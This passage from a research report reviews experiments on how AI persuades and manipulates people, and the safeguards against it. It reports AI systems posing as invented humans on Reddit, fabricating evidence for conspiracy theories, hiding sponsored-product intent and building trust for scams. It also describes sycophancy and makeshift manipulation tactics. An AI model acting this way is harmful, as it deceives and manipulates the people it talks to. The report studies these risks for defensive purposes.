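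By a rough calculation from the group averages, including the excluded people would reduce the human label's advantage from 5.9 to about 4.0 points if they had moved as far as the AI-label group. If they hadn't moved at all, the advantage would be about 1.7 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. It would disappear entirely only if they had become about 5 points *more* confident in their theory.

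It isn't clear that people change their minds less when they believe their partner is a machine. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debate participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with it, though the confidence interval ran from 3% to 83% and this is only a correlation. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in belief change between people who thought the "expert" was human and those who thought it was an AI. For the policy messages, excluding people who disbelieved their label increased the human label's lead from 1.0 to 1.8 points, which was still not statistically significant.

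The exclusions could thus explain part of the disagreement between Ballot and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues, but probably not all of it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that chatbots' reputation had worsened by the time they collected their data. Both ideas are still plausible guesses. Testing them would require running the same experiment on health and another subject at the same time, then repeating it in later years.

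### An experiment that could settle it

All these studies used text from one author, usually an AI, and changed the label. To explain why AI beats people, researchers need to test both human-written and AI-written text under each label, as in the invented table near the start of this report. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test closeness instead of persuasion.

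In one study, 334 university students exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner whose replies a human or an AI had written in advance. When the partner was labeled as human, the AI's replies created more closeness than the humans' did. The AI label reduced closeness, and participants who saw it also wrote shorter answers.

Feeling close to a partner is different from being persuaded by one, and prepared replies can't answer a participant's objections. A persuasion experiment would need live human persuaders who don't know whether their partner was told to expect a human or a chatbot, because knowing might change how they write. The AI would also have to reply as slowly as the humans, since one that replies in under a second can't pass for a person. Researchers would need to give every participant the same explanation for the wait, or a supposed chatbot that takes a minute and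 a half would seem broken. The AI might lose its lead when held to a human pace and length, as it did against the coached debaters, so a separate group should debate the AI running at full speed.

Half the conversations could concern a factual belief and half a matter of taste, and the human labels could include both an expert and an ordinary person. The researchers should analyse all participants according to the label they received, even those who doubted it, and ask about doubts only at the end.

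A questionnaire afterwards is not enough to measure counterarguing. Coders who don't know whether the partner was labeled an AI or a human could count the objections in each message, and some participants could list their unspoken objections before giving their final rating. The researchers should also randomly assign some participants to object to whatever they read. If an AI label persuades because people argue less, its advantage should shrink in that group. If it persuades because machines seem neutral, the advantage should remain. If the evidence in the messages is what persuades, the AI's text should persuade more than human-written text by about the same margin under either label.

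Such a study would have to be large. If ratings varied as much as they did in Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, it would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 2 percentage points. It would need about 8,700 to detect a 2-point difference between the label's effect on human words and its effect on AI words, and more to split the results by subject or type of human.

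## Whether the effect appears outside experiments

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk to a persuader. Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get someone to listen. Two critics accept that AI is persuasive in experiments but doubt that this gives it much influence elsewhere. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the difficulty lies in getting people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), written two weeks after the American midterm elections, argues that the studies' results don't carry over to real life.

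Tadepalli thinks the experiments make persuasion too easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to get it before the door closes. Volunteering also suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people trust it by default. The point about weak beliefs is the least convincing, since debunking dialogues also weakened firmly held conspiracy beliefs, but the point about attention is much stronger.

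People are lukewarm about such conversations even when a survey only describes them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, willingness to take part in political outreach averaged 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain on a scale from 1 to 7. Far fewer people take part when they are actually invited.

### Reaching a voter and persuading one

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. The effect on a whole population is therefore

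average change = share of people who receive the message × average change among those people

A conversation that moves people by 10 pp but reaches only one person in a hundred changes average opinion by 0.1 pp.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used this division to compare the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot and by advertisement. In their first survey experiment, some Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points a month later, so neither was clearly more persuasive once people were paying attention.

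The researchers then estimated the cost of getting people's attention. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI about politics, first without payment and then for a dollar. They also estimated the cost of conversations on Prolific, where people take surveys for money. Dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter.

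| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Advertising the unpaid invitation cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation. If 5% of those people are still persuaded a month later, the cost per persuaded person is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. A "persuaded voter" here means one additional supporter of the tuition policy, not an additional vote for a candidate.

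The AI's apparent advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect in real life, while the advertisement would keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where viewers aren't told to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the highest was 60%. Using 1% reduced the advertisement's effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05.

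With the median answer, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 pp and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter. To match that, a $2.39 conversation would have to lastingly persuade a third of the people who had it. The chatbot's effect probably shrinks outside surveys too. The researchers acknowledge that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. The researchers also counted a conversation as soon as someone had sent one message. Requiring two messages would have raised the cost with the dollar payment from $53 to about $73.

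Newer models may persuade people at lower cost. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' 2026 follow-up had an immediate effect of about 20 percentage points on the same policy. If the effect a month later were proportionally larger too, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $30 and $50, still well above $7. But the follow-up didn't measure how much of the effect lasted.

A better model also won't persuade people who never reply. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, 102 sent the chatbot a message and 73 sent a second. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Reaching everyone on Prolific in the United States, about 110,000 people, would persuade only 5,500 voters.

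### Campaign texts in 2026

Campaigns tried something similar on a larger scale in 2026. To support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 replied.

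Other figures come from NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, which includes interviews with companies that sell the technology. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the November midterms in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

| Invitation to talk | Sent to | Response |
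|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 people (1.2%) |
| Texts before the Wisconsin election | 1.1 million people | Just over 10,000 people (0.9%) |
| Vector Political's texts, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| Texts from one midterm campaign | Not stated | 1.7% of people |

A partner at Vector Political told NPR that the response rate was higher, at 5% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the number of conversations unless many voters received several texts. These numbers also come from the companies and campaigns themselves, and a company selling chatbots has no reason to understate the response.

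In the campaign Tadepalli cites, 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is longer than in any of the experiments described so far. But they were only two or three of every thousand people the campaign targeted.

Low response rates don't necessarily mean that people are avoiding AI. NPR reports that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Most people who ignored these texts were therefore ignoring a political message from a human, and some voters get several political messages a day. An earlier trial with phone calls also suggests this. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes a company that made hundreds of thousands of automated calls for about a dozen campaigns. Fewer than one in ten people picked up, whether the voice was human or AI, and most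 people called by one campaign's AI hung up within seconds.

Campaign chatbots also write differently from the AI that beat the champion debaters. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, advises campaigns to have the bot send one sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. That may be the right way to get a reply, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI that had to write briefly and slowly was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Convos' bots, however, answer within 30 seconds.

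Campaigns also use chatbots for purposes other than persuasion, such as finding out from the replies what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that the chatbots were another way to make people feel "seen and listened to", although Parsi is "personally pretty against AI".

### What election results can and can't reveal

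Taylor won in Wisconsin by a wide margin, but the texts can't have contributed much. If the AI shifted everyone who replied by 10 percentage points, as in the experiments with Canadian and Polish voters, that would amount to about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the people who received texts.

The same arithmetic weakens Tadepalli's argument from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the ads had changed many minds, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and Republicans lost badly.

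This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence about smaller ones, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The polls would also have picked up any effect the advertisements had early in the campaign, leaving no surprise on election day. More importantly, the experiments measured persuasion in conversation, and we can't infer much about that from the failure of AI-generated advertisements.

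Tadepalli's other evidence comes from foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The people behind these operations wanted to persuade and had few scruples, so their failure shows how difficult it is to get an audience, but not how an audience would have responded. OpenAI can also report only the operations it finds, which may be the clumsier ones.

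A campaign could learn much more by randomizing voters after they reply. The Wisconsin group, for example, could have assigned half of its 10,000 respondents to the persuasive assistant and half to one that only explained how and where to vote, then surveyed them all after the election. If everyone answered, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 pp. Detecting the 0.1 pp effect on everyone who got a text would take nearly 8 million people. The smaller experiment would show whether AI persuades voters who haven't signed up for a study, and the reply rate would show how many of them it can reach.

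### The secret experiment on Reddit

One experiment did test AI on people who didn't know they were in a study. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, they award it a "delta".

A team at the University of Zurich reported the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used accounts that users took to be human to comment on 1,061 posts. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, and another model compared them in pairs to choose one. A researcher checked it, and the team posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that a fast reply wouldn't reveal that an AI had written it.

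The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the AI also had the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. It was 9% for a model trained to write in the forum's style and 3% for human comments.

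Many human comments are hasty, so the 3% figure is easy to beat. But the version of the AI with personal information also beat 98% of the forum's best users, those who commented regularly and had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI did about as well without that information, which fits the weak results for tailoring arguments to people's profiles in other experiments.

The comparison with humans has other problems. The team didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and the AI skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Some users deleted their posts, and the researchers dropped these, leaving 478 of 1,061. If users who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's measured success rate would be too high. A delta is also a coarse measure, because a user can award one for a small change of view.

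Still, the result counts against the idea that AI persuades only people whom researchers pay to listen. The people who posted weren't paid and thought they were talking to other users, so trust in machines can't explain the deltas. In their survey experiment, Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. But the sceptics may still be right about attention, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, which very few voters do.

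The experiment caused an outcry because the researchers profiled people without their consent and planned to tell them only after it had ended. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists some of the identities the AI falsely claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Somebody who had suffered abuse might have confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. The university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher had reviewed every comment, but neither safeguard prevented the deception. The team abandoned the study after the backlash and never published it as a full paper.

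The lies are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. Readers may defer to a rape victim's account out of respect for the experience, so they may have awarded some deltas for an invented life instead of a good argument. Linch argues that the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would lie too. That is a fair point about manipulation, but the deceit makes the experiment less useful for explaining why AI's honest arguments persuade.

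### Conversations that people start themselves

Unlike campaigns, chatbots don't have to interrupt people, because users come to them. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that one in five British adults used an AI chatbot or AI search to find information about elections in 2026. That is more than 10 million people, about a thousand times as many as replied to the texts in Wisconsin.

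The best reply to the argument about attention is that nobody has to pay to reach someone who has come to a chatbot with a question. Chen and colleagues, who tested only a single conversation, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them.

Ordinary chatbot use differs from an argument, though. The assistant has no instructions to push a particular view, and the user chooses the subject and wording of the question. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked may ask for the best evidence that it was, and never ask whether the landing happened.

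Assistants also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support them. The AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, for example, mostly endorsed what participants already had in mind. An assistant like this will seldom start the kind of dispute in which AI beat the debaters. Daily use may instead make people surer of opinions they already hold, a belief change that experiments on persuading opponents can't detect.

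People who ask for advice can be influenced without an argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. The voter consulted Claude, which advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of City Council member Nithya Raman. Claude didn't have to overcome an opposing view, because the voter had already chosen the goal and only wanted to know how to achieve it.

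Wrong answers can also affect voters, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Anchor Change reports that the British research organisation Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions. The services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and falsely claimed that voters needed identification at polling stations. A voter without identification who believes that last claim may stay at home.

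These influences are hard to measure. Outsiders can study campaign advertisements, but conversations with chatbots are usually private, and voters who consult chatbots differ from those who don't. Linch thinks AI's persuasive ability is much less well understood than its ability in mathematics or computer security, and suspects that experiments may not reveal all of it. In an OpenAI test, for example, hired raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from r/ChangeMyView, well below the rank of the Zurich team's AI in the live forum. This comparison is loose because the Zurich team used several models and picked the best of 16 drafts, and because convincing a rater is different from changing the mind of the person who wrote the post.

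Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. That ability covers far more than debate, including building relationships, attracting attention and founding movements, so AI could still be better than any human debater in a typed conversation. The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI hasn't yet swung elections or made propaganda irresistible. It is much weaker evidence about whether chatbots change the opinions of the millions of people who ask them what to think, because hardly anyone has measured this.

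## What the explanations imply for manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, so an AI can change someone's mind without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. An AI persuades rationally if it shows a voter accurate figures on hospital waiting times, but it manipulates if it invents the figures or frightens the voter into deciding without thinking.

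Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, put more weight on secrecy. They define AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective the AI hides from them. By this definition, even true statements can be manipulative. If a publisher pays for a chatbot to praise a novel and the chatbot doesn't disclose the payment, it misleads the reader even if the praise is accurate.

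An AI can argue from evidence and still hide its intent. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the most effective instructions in the 2025 British policy experiments told the AI to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how much manipulative tactics add to an AI's persuasiveness. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that was pursuing a hidden goal, and the rest read one-sided information cards. One version of the AI was instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. The other was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such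 tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions.

Pressure tactics helped on some measures in the conversations about investments and supplements, but in the political conversations, counting appeals to fear would have revealed little about which version was more persuasive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution because most research on AI persuasion has used British and American participants.

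### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If people update because an AI's evidence is good, an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it argues against it. Costello and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI told to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also let the AI invent evidence. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

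One participant gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and backed it with fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

The table shows the average change in belief and, when the AI argued for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that an automated fact-check rated false.

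| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most of its safeguards | +13.6 pp | −12.1 pp | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 pp | −12.9 pp | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 pp | −11.0 pp | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 pp | −17.1 pp | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 pp | −25.3 pp | 88.6% |
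| Grok 4 | +20.9 pp | −18.5 pp | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one, and its ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. These experiments had no control conversation, but in earlier experiments, people who chatted about unrelated subjects barely changed their beliefs.

Participants also liked the misleading AI more. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial than the AI that argued against their theory. Trust in AI in general rose in both groups, but more among those who talked to the AI promoting the theory (0.52 versus 0.37 points on a 7-point scale). Participants rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased.

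People who already trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views, age and religiosity were not reliably related to how much people changed their minds. Trust in AI thus seems to make people easier to persuade but no more likely to end up right.

### What limited the damage

The correction in the chemtrails case was typical. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points when a second AI rebutted the false claims, and participants ended 5.8 points below where they had started. This is encouraging, but someone misled at home may never hear a correction, and the conditions in the experiment were close to ideal. The correction came right after the lie, from an AI that had the whole transcript, and participants had just read that they had probably been exposed to false information.

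Debunking also produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for the false theories more often raised belief slightly in many people.

The accuracy instruction did more, cutting the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds while leaving debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. By a rough calculation from the averages, these conversations account for somewhat less than half of the reduction in promotion's effect, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

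GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model tested alongside the last three in the table, usually did not promote a theory when told to, even without an instruction to be accurate. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of these conversations, argued against it in 63%, and refused in 16%. Participants it was supposed to convince became 14.0 points *less* sure of their theory. A capable model can therefore be hard to use for propaganda, but three rival models complied at least 88% of the time.

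Debunking a theory also changed what people would post publicly more than promoting one did. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 points. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe. That would slow the spread of a false belief, but it could also mean that friends don't learn of it and can't object.

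### Misleading people with true statements

Requiring accurate claims doesn't prevent all manipulation, because true statements can mislead. In the conversations where GPT-4o followed instructions to both promote the theory and use accurate claims, its effect was still 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction. It could select suggestive facts, omit context and let participants draw the wrong conclusion. For example, someone who reads only that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and has released few files about a later event may infer a plot that neither fact supports.

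The table also suggests that an AI's persuasiveness doesn't come from outright falsehood. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini or Grok, yet raised belief at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

It does agree with Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments against expert humans, in which false claims barely raised participants' suspicion that they were being lied to (the correlation of 0.05 mentioned earlier). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion. With a correlation this close to zero, people's sense that an argument is honest is almost worthless as a check on its accuracy.

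Since the audience can't enforce accuracy during the conversation, it depends on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

### Selling books

Companies have an obvious reason to use persuasive AI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

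When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. The share was similar, at 26.8%, when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to buy sponsored books. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade, not from the chat format itself.

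Only 22.3% of the people in that last group noticed any bias. When another version was instructed to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias.

Nearly all the chatbots praised the sponsored books, but how they treated the other books best predicted the choice. Sponsored books were most likely to sell when the AI raised doubts about the alternatives or described them in a flat sentence or two. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, a rule against false claims would do little to prevent such tactics, because a dull description of a good book can be accurate.

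Participants steered by the chatbot were as likely as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so they weren't obviously unhappy with it. After learning of the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep it. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no human salespeople, so it shows that AI can steer shoppers, but not that it does so better than a person. Choosing among popular books also matters much less than choosing a pension.

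### A week with a friendly stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks building an emotional bond by text before suggesting a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In the one division they could map in detail, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust.

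The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with a trained member of the university's staff and an AI, believing both were human. The conversations were platonic, and both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human with 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

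Those percentages represent only ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the humans doing the chatting were university staff on their regular duties, not professional criminals. The experiment makes it plausible that AI could take over much of this work, but gives only a rough idea of how well it would do. The insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 all reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran entirely on AI, and forced labour was still cheaper.

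The likely reasons for the AI's success best match the patience explanation. One volunteer called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". Volunteers sent it at least twice as many messages as they sent the human. They thought they were talking to a person, so the AI can't have benefited from trust in a machine's neutrality or from people arguing less because they knew their partner was a machine.

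### If evidence is what persuades

Each explanation of AI's persuasiveness implies a different danger and safeguard. If AI persuades people by supplying more evidence, it could mislead them by supplying bad evidence just as fast, and the natural safeguard is a rule requiring accuracy.

The results with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are good evidence that such a rule can work. But a person who wants to mislead will not add an accuracy instruction, so the rule has to be built into the model. Even then, a propagandist can choose another model. Some of the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

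Rules about individual claims will also miss arguments that mislead by selecting only certain true facts. A reviewer would have to judge whether the whole argument is fair, and reviewers will often disagree about that on political questions. For shopping, Salvi and colleagues instead suggest structural measures, such as separating the system that recommends products from the company's commercial goals and letting independent auditors inspect the system's instructions.

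Slowing an AI down to human speed would probably reduce its advantage, as it did against the coached debaters. But it would also reduce the advantage of an AI explaining vaccine safety.

### If people presume that machines are neutral

Presuming that an AI is neutral is dangerous when somebody has paid for its answers or written its instructions. The safeguard against this is to disclose who is behind the AI and what it is supposed to achieve. Researchers have tried several kinds of disclosure, from a plain label to notices that appear during the conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried one of the mildest, a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side.

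| What participants saw | Study | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | 12.6 pp | 13.1 pp |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning about promotion | Salvi and colleagues | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% (not a significant drop) |
| A short warning that AI can be told to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 pp | About half as large |
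| An AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | 12.6 pp | 6.3 pp |
| Notices during the chat that named tactics and hidden aims | Smith and colleagues | 15.3 pp | 3.3 pp |

Learning that a partner was trying to persuade them usually affected people a lot, unlike learning that it was a machine, which had little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the longer disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, according to the statistical model. It also led people to judge the campaign's methods more harshly and favour stronger penalties for it, so a campaign would have reason not to disclose its aims unless the law required it.

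The paper suggests the European Union's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules, which don't cover chatbots, require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data, to explain how they selected the audience.

The bookshop is the exception. Participants knew that the chatbot would promote certain books and could see which ones, but more than half still chose one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the product and didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. It is also possible that they didn't mind. A sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other, so following the advice costs the reader little. (The researchers collected the labelled group's data about three weeks after the unlabelled group's, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.)

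Orchinik and Rand's result is promising because the warning is easy to give. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), though this was a modest reduction of about 2 percentage points. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect. People's trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly.

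This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a general warning about AI bias had almost no effect. The wording may explain the difference, since warning people that an AI is biased is different from warning them that it has been instructed to persuade. The subject may also explain it, since Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, while DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct claims that most economists reject. Orchinik and Rand haven't tested their warning on factual beliefs.

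Warning people about an AI can make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT favoured the other party, people became less likely to give up mistaken beliefs about economics. Disclosing an AI's aim has a similar drawback. It would make propagandists less persuasive, but it would also reduce the effect of a health service that openly tries to persuade people to get vaccinated.

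### If people argue back too little

Another possible safeguard is to prompt people to object, because an AI that meets few objections can persuade people with weak arguments. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, giving people a reason to object reduced the AI label's advantage. An interface could ask, "What would someone who disagrees say?" before a person acts on advice. No experiment described here has tested whether such a question protects people from a manipulative AI.

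Smith and colleagues ran the closest test, in which 488 Americans asked an AI for advice while it secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After the AI's third reply, half of the participants began to see tags under its messages labelling the kind of pressure each one used. Clicking on a tag highlighted the relevant words and showed an explanation of the hidden aim they might serve.

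Belief moved 78% less among participants with the notices, who also rated the AI's intentions much lower (3.5 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale). In their replies, some disputed the AI's claims, some confronted it about its motives, and others told it to change how it was answering. The researchers classified all 1,927 replies into 16 such strategies, but participants chose their own, so the classification can't show which ones protected them.

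Participants' confidence did not indicate who needed help. They became about 11 points more confident in their answer whether or not they saw the notices, so those the AI had steered felt as sure as the others.

The AI in this experiment always manipulated, so we don't know how often such notices would wrongly appear when an assistant was honest, or whether people would start to ignore them. Earlier interviews give some idea about the second question. The 12 people interviewed read short tags under a message, but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat.

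### If patience is what wins people over

A patient persuader is most dangerous over weeks or months, when affection and habit can persuade someone whom a single argument wouldn't. Checking individual messages is poor protection against this. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters didn't correctly detect any of them, because nothing in the early stages of such a scam looks harmful by itself. The few alarms they raised were mistakes, such as treating friendly teasing as harassment.

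The researchers propose checking whole conversations for patterns, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by talk of money. This would work better for detecting scams, which eventually have to involve a request, than political influence, since a chatbot that nudges someone's views a little each week may never ask for anything. Companies would also have to analyse people's most private conversations, and they could mistake a genuine friendship for a scam because it might well include both affection and a discussion of savings.

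Developers could also directly limit how much a system persuades a user over time. A companion app might keep commercial recommendations out of personal conversations, or an assistant might remind a user that it has argued for the same position many times. There is little evidence for or against such limits.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets a simpler rule, requiring companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The rule also covers voice assistants, AI companions and social media bots, according to *One Month to Go* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. People must get this information clearly and no later than the first interaction, according to another law firm, Claeys & Engels.

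The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that they did not change this date. Ropes & Gray reports that the European Commission published final guidelines on the Act's transparency rules on 20 July.

The label experiments suggest that the disclosure duty alone will do little to make AI less persuasive. The experiment with the EU's own label was a somewhat unfair test of the law, however, because participants recognised the chatbot as AI anyway, and Article 50 exempts cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule matters most when an AI could pass for a human, as on Reddit or in the simulated scam. A label there would stop people from being deceived about what they were talking to, even if it didn't weaken the arguments. A scam that depends on affection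 for a 33-year-old consultant from Delhi is unlikely to work if the victim knows the consultant is software.

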